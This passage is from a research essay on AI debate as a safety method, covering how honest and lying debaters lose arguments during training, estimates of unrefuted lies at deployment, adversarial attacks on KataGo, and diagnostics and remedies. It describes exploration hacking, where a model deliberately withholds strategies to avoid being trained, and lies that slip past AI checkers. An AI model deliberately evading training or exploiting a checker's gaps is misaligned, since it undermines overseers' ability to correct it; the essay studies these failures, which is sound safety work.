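| The strongest critiques selected by Arcadia Alignment added little accuracy | Ordinary critiques already covered most errors | The questions were easy, and the estimates were noisy |

The description of the copying mistakes is probably the best evidence of a narrow honest debater, because it covers what the critic said when it was right. But it comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, with no figures for how many critiques fell into each group. Two strategies could also be enough. A critic that could only point out unjustified steps might still refute both lies in the ring-road example, the misleading comparison and the wrong division.

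The evidence on the lying debater is weaker, partly because the researchers scored proposals mainly by whether the final answer was correct. A proposer whose accuracy holds at 75% could be making many different mistakes or repeating the same one, and the accuracy curve would look the same. The wrong answers may also be honest mistakes, whose variety depends on which problems the model finds hard as well as on which errors get past the critic. Arnesen and colleagues did assign one side a wrong answer, but they reported how often the judge was right, not which kinds of false argument survived.

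## Which narrowing lets more lies through after training?

We have no count from these training runs of the lies that got past a trained model once people started using it. We can estimate the number with the earlier model, but the estimate depends on what people keep after training. They might use only the proposer's answers, keep a critic to check answers, or keep running and training the debates.

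### Three uses of the trained models

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, people need the debates only during training. After training, no critic challenges the proposer's lies, so the harm depends on how often it lies. If the lying debater narrowed during training, the proposer rarely tells the lies that debater dropped, at least on familiar questions. If the honest debater narrowed and the model could choose its answers, training may have taught the proposer to give false answers, which it will keep giving once the debates end.

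Irving and colleagues add that a model could simulate a debate before it answers. The simulated critic would have the same gaps as a real one, so lost refutations would matter again.

A developer could also keep the critic as a checker. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes this use for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an isolated data centre and sends back a paper. The developer trains a version of the model to assess the paper, runs n debates about it, and uses the paper only if it passes every debate.

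Repeating the debate can catch a flaw that the critic exposes occasionally, but not one it has almost stopped exposing. If the critic exposes a certain flaw in 5% of debates, a paper with that flaw passes all 10 of 10 debates 60% of the time and all 50 of 50 debates 8% of the time. If the critic exposes the flaw in 0.005% of debates, the paper still passes all 50 more than 99% of the time. Repetition also rejects more correct papers. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct paper in 2% of debates, requiring papers to pass all 50 rejects 64% of correct ones.

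Both kinds of narrowing leave a checker without a working refutation for some lies. A critic that is better than the judge on average, which is the condition for debate to help in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, can still fail on one family of lies. It may even do harm there if the judge takes its silence about a sum as a sign that the sum is right.

Under Buhl and colleagues' main plan, the developer continues to put each answer or action through a debate and regularly retrains the models with the same reward as before. If a lie returns, the honest debater gets practice against it, but some lies get through while it learns. In the earlier model, the number that get through doesn't depend on how common the lie is, because a rarer lie comes up less often but the debater takes proportionally longer to learn to challenge it.

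In the earlier example, the honest debater started with a 5% chance of refuting the lie when only the lying debater had narrowed, and a 0.005% chance when the honest debater had narrowed. With the same learning rate as before, 0.025, the honest debater misses the lie about 840 times in the first case before it refutes it half the time, and about 800,000 times in the second.

Whether 840 is acceptable depends on how much harm each lie can do. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to settings where a few errors cause little harm. They also need evidence that the debaters aren't missing strategies that would earn much more reward, and they say they don't yet know how to get it. They mainly worry about a model that avoids such strategies on purpose, but narrowing could make a debater miss them by accident.

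### Measuring the unchallenged share

When a critic is present, we can measure the damage as the share of lies that it fails to refute. Let qᵢ be the share of lies at deployment that come from family i, and sᵢ the chance that the honest debater gives a working refutation. The unchallenged share is

U = q₁ × (1 − s₁) + q₂ × (1 − s₂) + …

A lie's deployment share qᵢ can differ from pᵢ, its share during training. Suppose that by the end of the earlier run of 10,000 debates, the honest debater refutes every lie except the wrong division, so only this family contributes to U.

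| Who narrowed | Chance of refuting a wrong division after training | U if wrong divisions are 10% of deployment lies | U if deployment lies follow the training mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Lying debater | 5% | 9.5% | about 0.01% |
| Honest debater | 0.005% | 10% | about 90% |

The 90% figure assumes that the lying debater has moved to the gap and tells the wrong division 90% of the time. If no other lie wins, the lying debater goes from telling it 10% of the time to 90% in well under 1,000 debates. In the first row, the wrong division stays at 10% of lies throughout. If the lying debater moved towards the wrong division in that row too, the honest debater would get much more practice against it and U would end up lower.

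When the lie is equally common at deployment, the two kinds of narrowing are almost equally bad, at 9.5% and 10%. The large difference in the last column comes from how often the lie is told. When the honest debater narrows, the lying debater moves towards whatever wins, so the lie becomes common. The lie stays rare after the lying debater narrows, until something changes, such as the questions or the model that the critic is checking. The honest debater's narrowing therefore lets more lies through by default, and the lying debater's narrowing becomes about as bad only if the dropped lies return.

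The 9.5% is close to the worst case for a narrowed lying debater, because it assumes the lie became rare before the honest debater had learned to refute it. If the honest debater had reached 99% first and kept the skill, U would be 0.1%. If it had reached 99% but later forgotten enough to fall to 40%, U would be 6%.

But a lying debater can drop most of its families of lies at once without losing reward, because it needs only one lie that does as well as the others. Suppose it drops eight families, and each later makes up 5% of deployment lies. If the honest debater refutes lies from these families 5% of the time, U is 38%.

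U also doesn't measure how many lies there are. If people check 100,000 answers, 2% of them are false, and U is 9.5%, then 190 lies go unchallenged. If the proposer has instead learned from an unrefuted lie to give false answers half the time, and U is 90%, then 45,000 lies go unchallenged.

### Four combinations of narrowing

Both debaters can narrow in the same run. The table compares the four possible combinations for the wrong division.

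| Who narrowed | Warning during training | Chance of self-repair | Harm at deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | The lie wins at first, then less and less | Good, since the lie and its refutation both appear often | Low |
| Lying debater only | Almost none, since the lie hardly appears | Poor during training, better if the lie returns later | Low until the lie returns, then moderate to high |
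| Honest debater only | Strong, since the same lie keeps winning | Good if the refutation is merely uncommon, poor if it is almost gone | High from the start |
| Both | Almost none, since the honest debater wins nearly every debate | Almost none | Low until the lie returns, then high and lasting |

In the last row, the probability that a single debate contains both the wrong division and its refutation is 5 in a billion. At that rate, the honest debater would need about 8 billion debates to learn to refute the lie half the time, compared with about 10 million if only the lying debater had narrowed.

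The last row also assumes that the lying debater has settled on lies that the honest debater still refutes. For example, the lying debater might only invent quotations while the honest debater only checks them. Every lie in training then fails, and both debaters look reliable. If the lying debater had settled on a lie that the honest debater can't refute, the lie would keep winning and the run would look like the third row.

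Even the strong warning in the third row requires someone who knows which answers are false. In mathematics, a developer can compare the winning answer with the answer key. But people most need debate for questions that nobody can check, and on those questions a false answer that wins every debate looks the same as a true one that does.

### Do the two sides narrow together?

How often both sides narrow depends on whether one side's narrowing makes the other's more likely. Suppose the lying debater has a 10% chance of losing the wrong division, and the honest debater has a 10% chance of losing its refutation. Both losses happen in 1% of runs if they are independent, and in 10% if they always occur together.

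If the honest and lying debaters share one network, they could lose the same ability together. Writing a false sum and exposing one both draw on the ability to do the sum. Once neither role does sums in debates, training no longer reinforces that ability, and updates for other arguments can weaken it in both roles. Using separate networks would remove this link, but Kenton and colleagues note that it would double the memory needed.

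The reward works in the opposite direction by making a lie more common once the honest debater stops refuting it. This makes it harder for both sides to lose the same family, as long as the lying debater still samples the lie often enough. If the honest debater loses the refutation first, the lie usually becomes common, but if the lie disappears first, the refutation can fade without penalty.

Safety training provides some evidence about opponents that learn together. In Liu and colleagues' work, co-training kept the attacks varied, but the benefit may not last. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updating the defender delayed the attacker's narrowing, but the runs with and without updates had converged by iteration 24. These comparisons measure the effect of a learning opponent. Measuring the effect of shared weights would require training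 the same pair of debaters once with one network and once with two.

### Does practice help against lies the debater hasn't met?

A narrow lying debater does less damage if skill at refuting some lies carries over to others, but the carry-over has to be fairly strong. At the 1% rate used earlier, 10,000 debates raise the honest debater's chance of refuting the wrong division only from 5% to 5.6%, and U falls from 9.5% to 9.4%. If each debate about another lie is worth 10% of a debate about the wrong division, the chance reaches 50% and U falls to 5%, as if the lying debater had never narrowed.

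In tests, trained critics usually still help on subjects outside their training. *RefCritic* (2025) trained critics on mathematics and measured how often another model solved a problem after using the critique to revise its answer. On programming problems, one 14-billion-parameter model's success rate was 20.9% with an untrained critic and 22.9% with a trained one. Another model's rose from 52.4% to 54.1%. The gains on difficult science questions were 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points. The paper reports larger gains on mathematics, so only some of the skill carried over.

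In *Critique-RL* (2025), even a critic with only supervised training raised a reasoning model's accuracy from 21.6% to 29.8% on TheoremQA, a test covering mathematics, engineering, physics and finance. The gain on the more familiar mathematics test was only 1 point, but the model had less room to improve there because it already solved 84.6% of the problems without help. The paper also reports that critics trained with reinforcement learning did better than its baselines on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

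*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic only on programming, then had it judge answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The critic was 64.3% accurate overall, comparable to much stronger models, and did best on code. This score reflects both what the model could already do and what training added, so it doesn't measure how much the training carried over to other subjects.

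These results are encouraging for a debater that meets a new subject, but they don't show that it would catch a new family of lies. A critic that learned to find unjustified steps in algebra may find the same kind of mistake in a program, and it could do well on every one of these tests without ever checking a quotation. The mistakes were also mostly ordinary errors that nobody had selected for getting past the critic, whereas a lying debater that learns from its wins selects lies that do get past it.

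Training against a learning opponent may prepare a model for more of these attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that self-play with an attacker made defenders more robust on held-out tests. They used a varied group of defenders so that the attacker wouldn't overfit to one. But a defender that improves on average can still have a weakness that a determined opponent can find.

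### What happened to superhuman Go programs

The clearest example of such a gap comes from Go. KataGo learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, and one might expect self-play to have exposed any simple trick by then.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network but couldn't see its weights. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. After the researchers blocked that trick and trained again, the attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often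 didn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to beat the best human players. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Yet the attacker lost to amateurs, who aren't fooled by the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games without computer help.

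In debate, the ring corresponds to a lie that a debater has not met in training. KataGo's self-play opponents presumably didn't set this trap often enough for it to learn a defence. KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions taken from the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even with little search. But after more training, a slightly different version of the attack won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

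Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences, starting with later versions of KataGo that had practised more on the attack. They also put one version through nine rounds in which an attacker found a new weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. To check whether KataGo's design caused the weakness, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. They could train a new attacker that often won in every case.

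| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-cyclic, gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
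| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers in the series. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, but the defence doesn't work well against new versions of that attack. In a later attempt, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined two types of network and cut an adversary program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%.

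To a human player, the cyclic attacks are much alike and about equally hard to stop. We would put them in one family because the same defence works against all of them, but KataGo had to learn to stop them almost one by one. An honest debater could have the same problem. We assumed earlier that practice against invented quotations from engineers also prepares it for invented quotations from the police. If that is wrong, a lying debater that drops only some of the lies in a family can still leave lies that the honest debater has never faced.

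The comparison with debate has limits. KataGo learned Go entirely from self-play, whereas a language model has read huge amounts of text, including many false arguments and replies to them, before its first debate. The language model may therefore be able to answer lies that never came up in debate training. Wang and colleagues also caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

The experiments also don't establish that KataGo narrowed, because it may never have learned to defend a ring. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the latest network worked poorly against a much earlier one. KataGo may have lost a defence that the earlier network had, or the attack may have relied on habits that the earlier network didn't have. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because facing only one opponent with the same strength and approach may discourage exploration,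 but they didn't test a different training method.

The win rates measure what happens when an opponent searches for a gap with a great deal of computing power and many chances to query the program. They show how small sᵢ can be for an unmet lie, but not how large qᵢ will be. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had ever exploited these weaknesses. After the attack became public, other players used it to beat several of the top programs.

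## How can one find which side has narrowed and restore what it lost?

Suppose a training run ends with the honest debater winning 99% of its debates. Either it can refute nearly every lie, or the lying debater has stopped telling the lies that would beat it. We can distinguish these cases only by testing the honest debater on lies that its current opponent rarely tells.

### What each test would show

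The table applies five measurements to the ring-road debate. In every column, the honest debater refutes 99% of invented quotations and misleading comparisons, so the columns differ only on wrong divisions. In the second column, the honest debater has had no practice against wrong divisions and refutes only 40% of them. The honest debater wins whenever it refutes the lie and loses otherwise.

| Measurement | Nothing lost | Lying debater narrowed | Honest debater narrowed | Both narrowed |
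| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong divisions as a share of lies told | 10% | 0.01% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Honest debater's win rate in self-play | 99% | 99% | 10% | 99% |
| Its win rate against an early lying debater that uses wrong divisions 10% of the time | 99% | 93% | 89% | 89% |
| Its win rate against planted wrong divisions | 99% | 40% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Its win rate against a fresh lying debater that has found its weakest point | 99% | 40% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

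The honest debater's win rate in self-play falls only when that debater alone has narrowed, and measuring it requires knowing which side was honest. When a critic starts losing to a proposer in training, the critic may have lost its refutations, or the proposer may be making fewer mistakes. All of these tests therefore need questions with known answers, or false arguments written by the developer.

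Policy entropy isn't in the table because almost any value could appear in any column. It is easy to track, and a sharp fall is a good reason to run the other tests, but it doesn't show whether the debater lost a redundant phrasing or its only working refutation.

Counting the types of lies is more useful. A developer can sample the lying debater's speeches and have another model sort them by type of flaw, as Liu and colleagues did with attacks on safety-trained models. The developer needs about 300 speeches for a 95% chance of seeing a lie that the debater tells 1% of the time, and about 30,000 for one that it tells 0.01% of the time.

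A developer could find out which side narrowed first by tracking, across saved copies of the models, how often the lying debater tells each family of lies and how often the honest debater refutes it. If wrong divisions, for example, became rare while the honest debater was still refuting them well, and it got worse at refuting them later, the lying debater narrowed first. If the refutation rate fell while wrong divisions were still common, the honest debater narrowed first.

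### Playing against old checkpoints

We can test whether the honest debater has lost skills by running debates with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If the final honest debater loses to an early lying debater that it used to beat, it has forgotten something. If an early honest debater beats the current lying debater more often than the final honest debater does, the final one has lost a refutation that used to work.

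The checkpoints that Kenton and colleagues compared were probably too close together to show which side has narrowed. A full comparison of 20 checkpoints per side, with 200 debates per pairing, takes 80,000 debates, eight times as many as the example training run. Testing only the final honest debater against all 20 lying debaters takes 4,000.

An overall win rate can still hide the loss. With 200 debates, the uncertainty is about two percentage points, small enough to distinguish the table's 93% from 99%. But if the early lying debater used wrong divisions only 1% of the time, the win rate would be 98.4%, which we couldn't distinguish from 99%. Sorting the debates by family of lie and comparing win rates within each family is better.

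Old checkpoints can't reveal a lie that no version of the lying debater told, or a refutation that no version of the honest debater had.

### Planting lies

A developer can write lies from known families, present them to the honest debater as an opponent's claims, and count how many it refutes. This measures the refutation rate s directly, even when the lying debater has stopped telling those lies.

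If none of n replies works, we can be about 95% confident that s is below 3/n. So if the honest debater fails all 750 attempts, s is probably below 0.4%. In the earlier model, a debater that starts below that level can't learn to refute the lie half the time within 10,000 debates, even if it faces the lie in every one. We can therefore use planted lies to tell whether more debate training is likely to fix a gap.

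The developer can score each reply on whether it identifies the flaw and, separately, on whether the judge accepts it. If replies often identify the flaw but the judge rejects them, the judge may be the problem. The developer also needs to decide what the judge should evaluate. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the final answer was correct, so a judge that had spotted bad reasoning might still have to work out the right answer. For such a judge, a planted flaw should change the final answer, and a good refutation should make that change clear.

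A failure may also mean that the honest debater doesn't know enough about the subject. Brown, Kirch and colleagues tested a critic that had mostly stopped challenging lies about health, and avoided this problem by using only questions that the underlying model could answer correctly by itself. At first the critic caught 8% of these lies, compared with 56% for the original model. After 6,380 training steps with a perfect judge, it caught about 74% and was still improving, while a model without the blind spot had levelled off near 90%.

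The main weakness of planted lies is that someone has to think of them. A debater could pass tests on all three ring-road families and still fail on a fourth that nobody thought of. A lie written by a developer may also be easier to refute than one a debater has refined over thousands of wins.

### Training a fresh opponent

The developer can freeze the honest debater and train a new lying debater against it, which can uncover lies that the developer didn't think of. The highest win rate that any lying strategy could reach against the frozen debater would measure how far that debater can be exploited. The attacks on KataGo worked this way and found weaknesses that years of ordinary play had missed.

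A trained opponent only approximates the best response, though. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), which has language models write problem-solving programs, notes that best responses can rarely be computed exactly. If the fresh opponent finds a winning lie, the gap is real, but the gap may still exist if it finds none.

The fresh opponent should start from a model that hasn't been through debate training, or from several different models, rather than from the current lying debater, which now uses the unrefuted lie too rarely to relearn it quickly. Suppose the honest debater never refutes wrong divisions and refutes 90% of other lies. With the learning rate of 0.025 used throughout, a lying debater that starts by using wrong divisions 1% of the time needs about 2,400 debates before it uses them half the time. A copy of the narrowed lying debater, which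 uses them 0.01% of the time, needs about 220,000.

The same method can test a frozen lying debater. If a fresh honest debater quickly learns to refute a lie that keeps beating the trained honest debater, a working refutation exists and the trained debater has lost it or never found it. If the fresh debater also fails, the refutation may be too hard to find, or the judge may not accept it.

### Bringing back missing lies

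Some remedies give the honest debater more lies to practise against, while others give it refutations it can't produce itself. A remedy aimed at the wrong side may do very little. For example, more wrong divisions don't help a debater that refutes them once in 20,000 attempts, and worked refutations of common lies don't prepare it for a rare one.

| Remedy | Effect on missing lies | Effect on missing refutations | Main cost |
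| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy bonus | Slows their loss | Slows their loss | May reward rewording or nonsense |
| Pool of past opponents | Restores lies that an earlier version told | More practice only | Storing and running old models |
| Opponents trained to exploit | Can find new ones | More practice only | Extra training runs |
| Response oracles | Can find new ones | Keep old debaters that had them | Extra training runs and many test debates |
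| Noisy best responses | May keep more in use | May keep more in use | Less accurate rewards |
| Planted lies | Restore known families | More practice only | Writing the lies |
| Worked refutations | None | Supply them | Someone must know the refutation |
| Separate weights | Less interference | Less interference | About twice the memory |

An **entropy bonus** adds a small reward for spreading probability over more choices. It could help both sides, but it is most useful to a lying debater whose lies all lose, because that debater gets no other reward for keeping its lies varied.

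An entropy bonus is much better at preventing losses than at reversing them. Suppose the probability that the lying debater tells a particular lie has fallen to 0.0001, with the rest split evenly between two other lies. At a weight of 0.01, the bonus pushes that probability back up with a gradient of about 0.0000085, and recovery through the bonus alone would take several million debates. If the lie always won and the honest debater refuted the other two 90% of the time, the ordinary reward would push about ten times as hard, but recovery would still take some 220,000 debates.

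Jin and colleagues found that a bonus preserved entropy in mathematics without hurting accuracy. In debate, a bonus on individual tokens might only make the lying debater reword the lie it uses most. A bonus on the mix of lie families would come closer to restoring the range of lies, but it needs a reliable way to sort lies into families during training.

With a **pool of past opponents**, a debater faces an older version of its opponent in some debates. Suppose the honest debater's success against wrong divisions has dropped to 40%, it faces an old lying debater in one debate out of five, and those old versions use wrong divisions 5% of the time. Wrong divisions then make up 1% of all debates, and the honest debater needs about 6,600 debates to return to 50%. If the developer favours old opponents that still beat the honest debater, so that wrong divisions make up 10% of debates, it needs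 only about 660.

DeepMind used this approach in AlphaStar, a program that reached the highest league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its main agents played against themselves and past opponents, and played more often against opponents that frequently beat them. They also played against **exploiters**, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others rather than to play well against everyone. The developers periodically reset exploiters to a model trained on human games, so that each new attempt began with a broad range of strategies. This approach required much more training, since only three of the twelve agents being trained were main agents.

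A debate version would train a separate lying debater, the exploiter, to beat the current honest one, then add it to the pool. This is most useful when debaters can choose their own answers and have almost stopped lying. The developer could discard the exploiter afterwards, so the model that people use needn't learn to argue for false positions. However, the exploiter can only show which lies the honest debater fails to refute, and the honest debater still has to find the replies.

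**Planting lies in training** takes fewer resources. A developer can put wrong divisions into 10% of debates regardless of which lies the lying debater chooses. A few planted lies may largely restore a skill the honest debater has only partly lost, but they don't adapt as it learns, so it may still miss similar lies. KataGo's practice against one attack didn't protect it from a slight variation.

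Brown and colleagues found that how quickly accuracy recovers on a missing topic can depend heavily on how much practice the debaters get on it. In self-play debates between copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, they instructed the debaters to underperform on health questions. When health questions made up about 14% of each training batch, accuracy on them recovered much more slowly than accuracy on other topics. When they made up half, accuracy on health and other topics recovered at the same rate. When there were none, training on other topics barely improved accuracy on health questions.

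Without the instruction, training on other topics carried over to health almost completely, and the mix of questions made no difference. So probably only some gaps need extra practice. Both groups of questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers measured correct answers rather than refutations, so we can't use 50% as a target for planted lies.

### Building a population of debaters

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) combine saved opponents with trained exploiters. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which keeps a population of policies for each player. For debate, it would work as follows.

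1. Play every honest debater in the population against every lying debater and record the results in a table.
2. Use the table to decide how often to choose each debater.
3. Train a new honest debater against that mix of lying debaters, and a new lying debater against the mix of honest ones.
4. Add both to the population and repeat.

The "oracle" is whatever produces the best response in the third step. In debate, this would be a reinforcement learning run.

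The mix chosen in the second step determines whether the honest debater stays broad. Suppose the only honest debater so far, A, refutes invented quotations and wrong divisions, and a new lying debater beats it with the misleading comparison. If the mix follows the Nash equilibrium of the results so far, it consists entirely of the misleading comparison, because no other lie wins. The next honest debater, B, can then win every training debate by listing the crash counts of earlier years, so it has no reason to learn to refute invented quotations or wrong divisions.

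The population now contains a refutation for every lie, but neither debater knows them all. If the developer picks A or B at random before each debate, the lying debater can win half the time whichever lie it tells. A single debater that knew all three refutations would never lose. If the mix had given all three lies equal weight, B would have had to learn all three refutations. A developer with a finished population could also let both A and B criticise each answer, as long as the judge could tell which critique was right.

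*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) reports a similar problem in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Its oracle is a language model that writes a program to beat the programs in the current population. When the model concentrates on a single opponent, it can write a narrow program that beats it but does badly against others. Keeping five opponents in the prompt encourages more general programs. The model also did better when it read plain descriptions of its opponents' strategies rather than their code, though the results with code varied widely. An honest debater might benefit from a written list of known flaws to check for, which would take far fewer resources than training.

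The computation required grows with the population. *COvolve* (2026), which uses PSRO to develop both programs and the environments that test them, evaluates every pairing. Under the same approach, adding one debater to each side of a population with ten per side creates 21 new pairings. At 200 debates per pairing, that is 4,200 test debates, in addition to the two training runs.

We don't yet know how well PSRO would work for debate training. The rock-paper-scissors experiments produce short programs without changing the language model's weights. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* computes exact best responses to keep noise from reinforcement learning out of its comparisons. A debate developer couldn't compute exact best responses, and an oracle that can't find a rare refutation would add another debater that misses it too.

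### Adding noise to best responses

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how a player can learn when it has too many possible moves to list. They measured learning by regret, which is how much more reward the player would have earned by using the best single strategy from the start. In a zero-sum game, if both players keep their average regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

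They compared two kinds of oracle. A pure oracle returns the strategy that would have done best against everything the opponent has done so far. A smooth oracle adds a random number to each strategy's total reward before picking the highest. The noise has little effect when one strategy is far ahead, but it varies the choice among strategies that are about equally good, which makes the player harder to predict and exploit.

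The difference is enormous in theory. Suppose a speech consists of only 100 yes-or-no choices, which gives N = 2¹⁰⁰ possible speeches. With a pure oracle, an efficient learner's regret can be on the order of √N, or about 10¹⁵, so it may learn nothing useful in any realistic number of debates. With a smooth oracle, regret over T debates is on the order of

√(T × ln N)

For 10,000 debates, this is about 830, or 0.08 per debate, ignoring constant factors. But the result assumes that the oracle can find the best of all N speeches, which a narrowed debater fails to do.

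The experiment was much more modest than the theory. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for both debaters and the judge, on 100 of the easier questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. One debater defended the correct answer, and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. After each round, the judge gave them its probability for each answer. The researchers imitated a smooth oracle by adding random errors to the probabilities the debaters saw, by sampling the debaters' words more randomly, or both.

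With both kinds of noise, the judge chose the correct answer significantly more often than with neither (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because three noisy versions were compared with the same control, and the result would not be significant after correcting for three comparisons. Both debaters received the noise, so we can't tell which side it helped.

This experiment didn't change any model's weights, so it tested whether noise improves a single debate but did not test whether noise keeps debaters from gradually losing the ability to produce some arguments over many debates. Random sampling may help a debater use a reply that still has a 5% probability. If the probability is 0.005%, the debater would need far more samples or a much larger change to its probabilities.

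### Supplying missing refutations

When an honest debater almost never produces a working refutation, the most direct remedy is to collect lies with written-out refutations and train the model to reproduce those refutations. Unlike reinforcement learning, this doesn't require the model to find a refutation itself first.

In the earlier model, about 280 examples raise the chance of refuting the wrong division from 0.005% to 5%, and about 440 raise it to 50%. Reinforcement learning, by comparison, needs 800,000 debates, even when every one contains the lie. The exact figures depend on the model's simple assumptions, but experiments by Razin and colleagues support the large gap between the two methods. It might be practical to use examples until the debater succeeds a few percent of the time, then let debate training improve its replies.

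One objection is that people need debate most when they can't write the refutation themselves. Several workarounds exist, but none covers every case.

- **Old checkpoints.** If the honest debater used to know the refutation, an earlier version can supply it.
- **The original model.** A model that hasn't been through debate training may still produce the reply 5% of the time. Sixty attempts then give a 95% chance of at least one success.
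- **Hints.** The developer can plant a flaw and tell the honest debater where it is. If the debater can then explain it to the judge, the developer can train it to give the same reply without the hint.
- **Easier lies.** The developer can start with a glaring error in a short calculation and gradually make it harder to spot. This resembles the one approach that worked for Prakash and Buvanesh when their model never succeeded on the original problems.

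A debater trained on examples may memorise the wording instead of learning to find the flaw. To check this, the developer should test it on planted lies from the same family that look different from the examples.

Worked refutations also don't keep a skill in use once the honest debater has learned it. If the lying debater stops telling the lie, the honest debater may forget the refutation again, so the developer needs to combine the examples with planted lies or a pool of old opponents.

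Giving the debaters separate weights could slow this fading, because updates to one would not affect the other. But what a shared model learns in one role may help it in the other. For example, practice at solving problems may help a critic find mistakes. Freezing the main model and giving each debater a small add-on set of weights would take less memory than two full models.

Giving the proposer and critic separate weights wouldn't separate honest debating from lying, because the critic does both. Guan and Hou used separate weights for their two debaters, but neither debater learned much, so their results don't show whether the separation helped.

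### Exploration guarantees

The tests so far can find particular gaps, but a developer who wants to rely on debate for safety needs evidence that no important gap remains. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence an exploration guarantee, and their proposed argument that an AI research agent is safe depends on it.

The argument has four steps. Training teaches the debaters to play the game close to an equilibrium, play near equilibrium is mostly honest, continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use, and the remaining errors are too few to cause serious harm. The problem is in the first step. A developer can see that rewards have stopped rising, but this only shows that training has settled, possibly at a point where small changes don't help but a very different strategy would win much more often.

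Buhl and colleagues mainly worry about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For instance, it might withhold a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. They call their view that this is the main danger "mostly a hunch". They also say ordinary training might get stuck before it reaches the equilibrium, and that they don't have good evidence against this. Accidental narrowing is one way training could get stuck.

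An exploration guarantee would show that a model isn't losing much reward by failing to try some strategy. Unlike attempts to detect bad motives, it applies whether or not the model avoids the strategy on purpose, so a guarantee strong enough to rule out exploration hacking should also rule out large losses from accidental narrowing.

A guarantee would have to cover both debaters, because one for the honest debater alone would miss the problem in the second column of the first table. There, the honest debater wins 99% of its debates, so it gives up almost no reward by being bad at refuting wrong divisions. The lying debater does give up reward, since it could win 60% of the time by switching to wrong divisions.

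Buhl and colleagues suggest six early ideas for obtaining such a guarantee:

- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much the best one earns.
- Study the network's internal workings to predict whether it settled because it reached an equilibrium or because it failed to explore.
- Use structure in the network's weights to check whether some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on reward.
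- Build models that deliberately avoid exploring, and check whether methods that force exploration work on them.
- Train one debater further while holding the other fixed.

The last idea is close to the fresh-opponent test. In it, Bob keeps training against a fixed Alice. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, this is evidence that she wasn't holding back better strategies.

The debaters can pass this test even when one of them has narrowed. If Alice always gives the wrong division and Bob refutes it 0.005% of the time, 10,000 debates contain 0.5 working refutations on average, so Bob probably learns nothing. Alice's reward then stays high even though her lie has a simple refutation. If Alice has stopped giving the wrong division, Bob never sees it, however long he trains. To catch both problems, the developer would need to train each side in turn, from starting points that still produce a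 wide range of arguments.

Sampling from a trusted model can also miss the refutation. If that model has the same gap as the debater and produces the refutation 0.005% of the time, 1,000 samples have only a 4.9% chance of including it.

### Continuing to train after release

An exploration guarantee at the end of training wouldn't be enough if the questions or the model's behaviour later changed, so Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training while the model is in use.

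This works only in what they call a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues suggest that total harm, compared with that of a perfectly aligned system, could then grow no faster than the order of

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε × T

where ε is the error rate that remains even at the equilibrium training can reach. If we divide by T and ignore constant factors, average harm per decision is ρ × (k/√T + ε). With k = 100, the first part is 0.1ρ after a million decisions and 0.01ρ after 100 million. The second part never shrinks.

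We can use this to see which gaps continued training is likely to repair. If a dropped lie returns and the honest debater can still refute it fairly often, the harm is mostly in the part that shrinks with training. If the debater almost never finds the refutation, the lie acts like a permanent addition to ε. The formula assumes that training works well enough to avoid that second case, so it can't replace an exploration guarantee.

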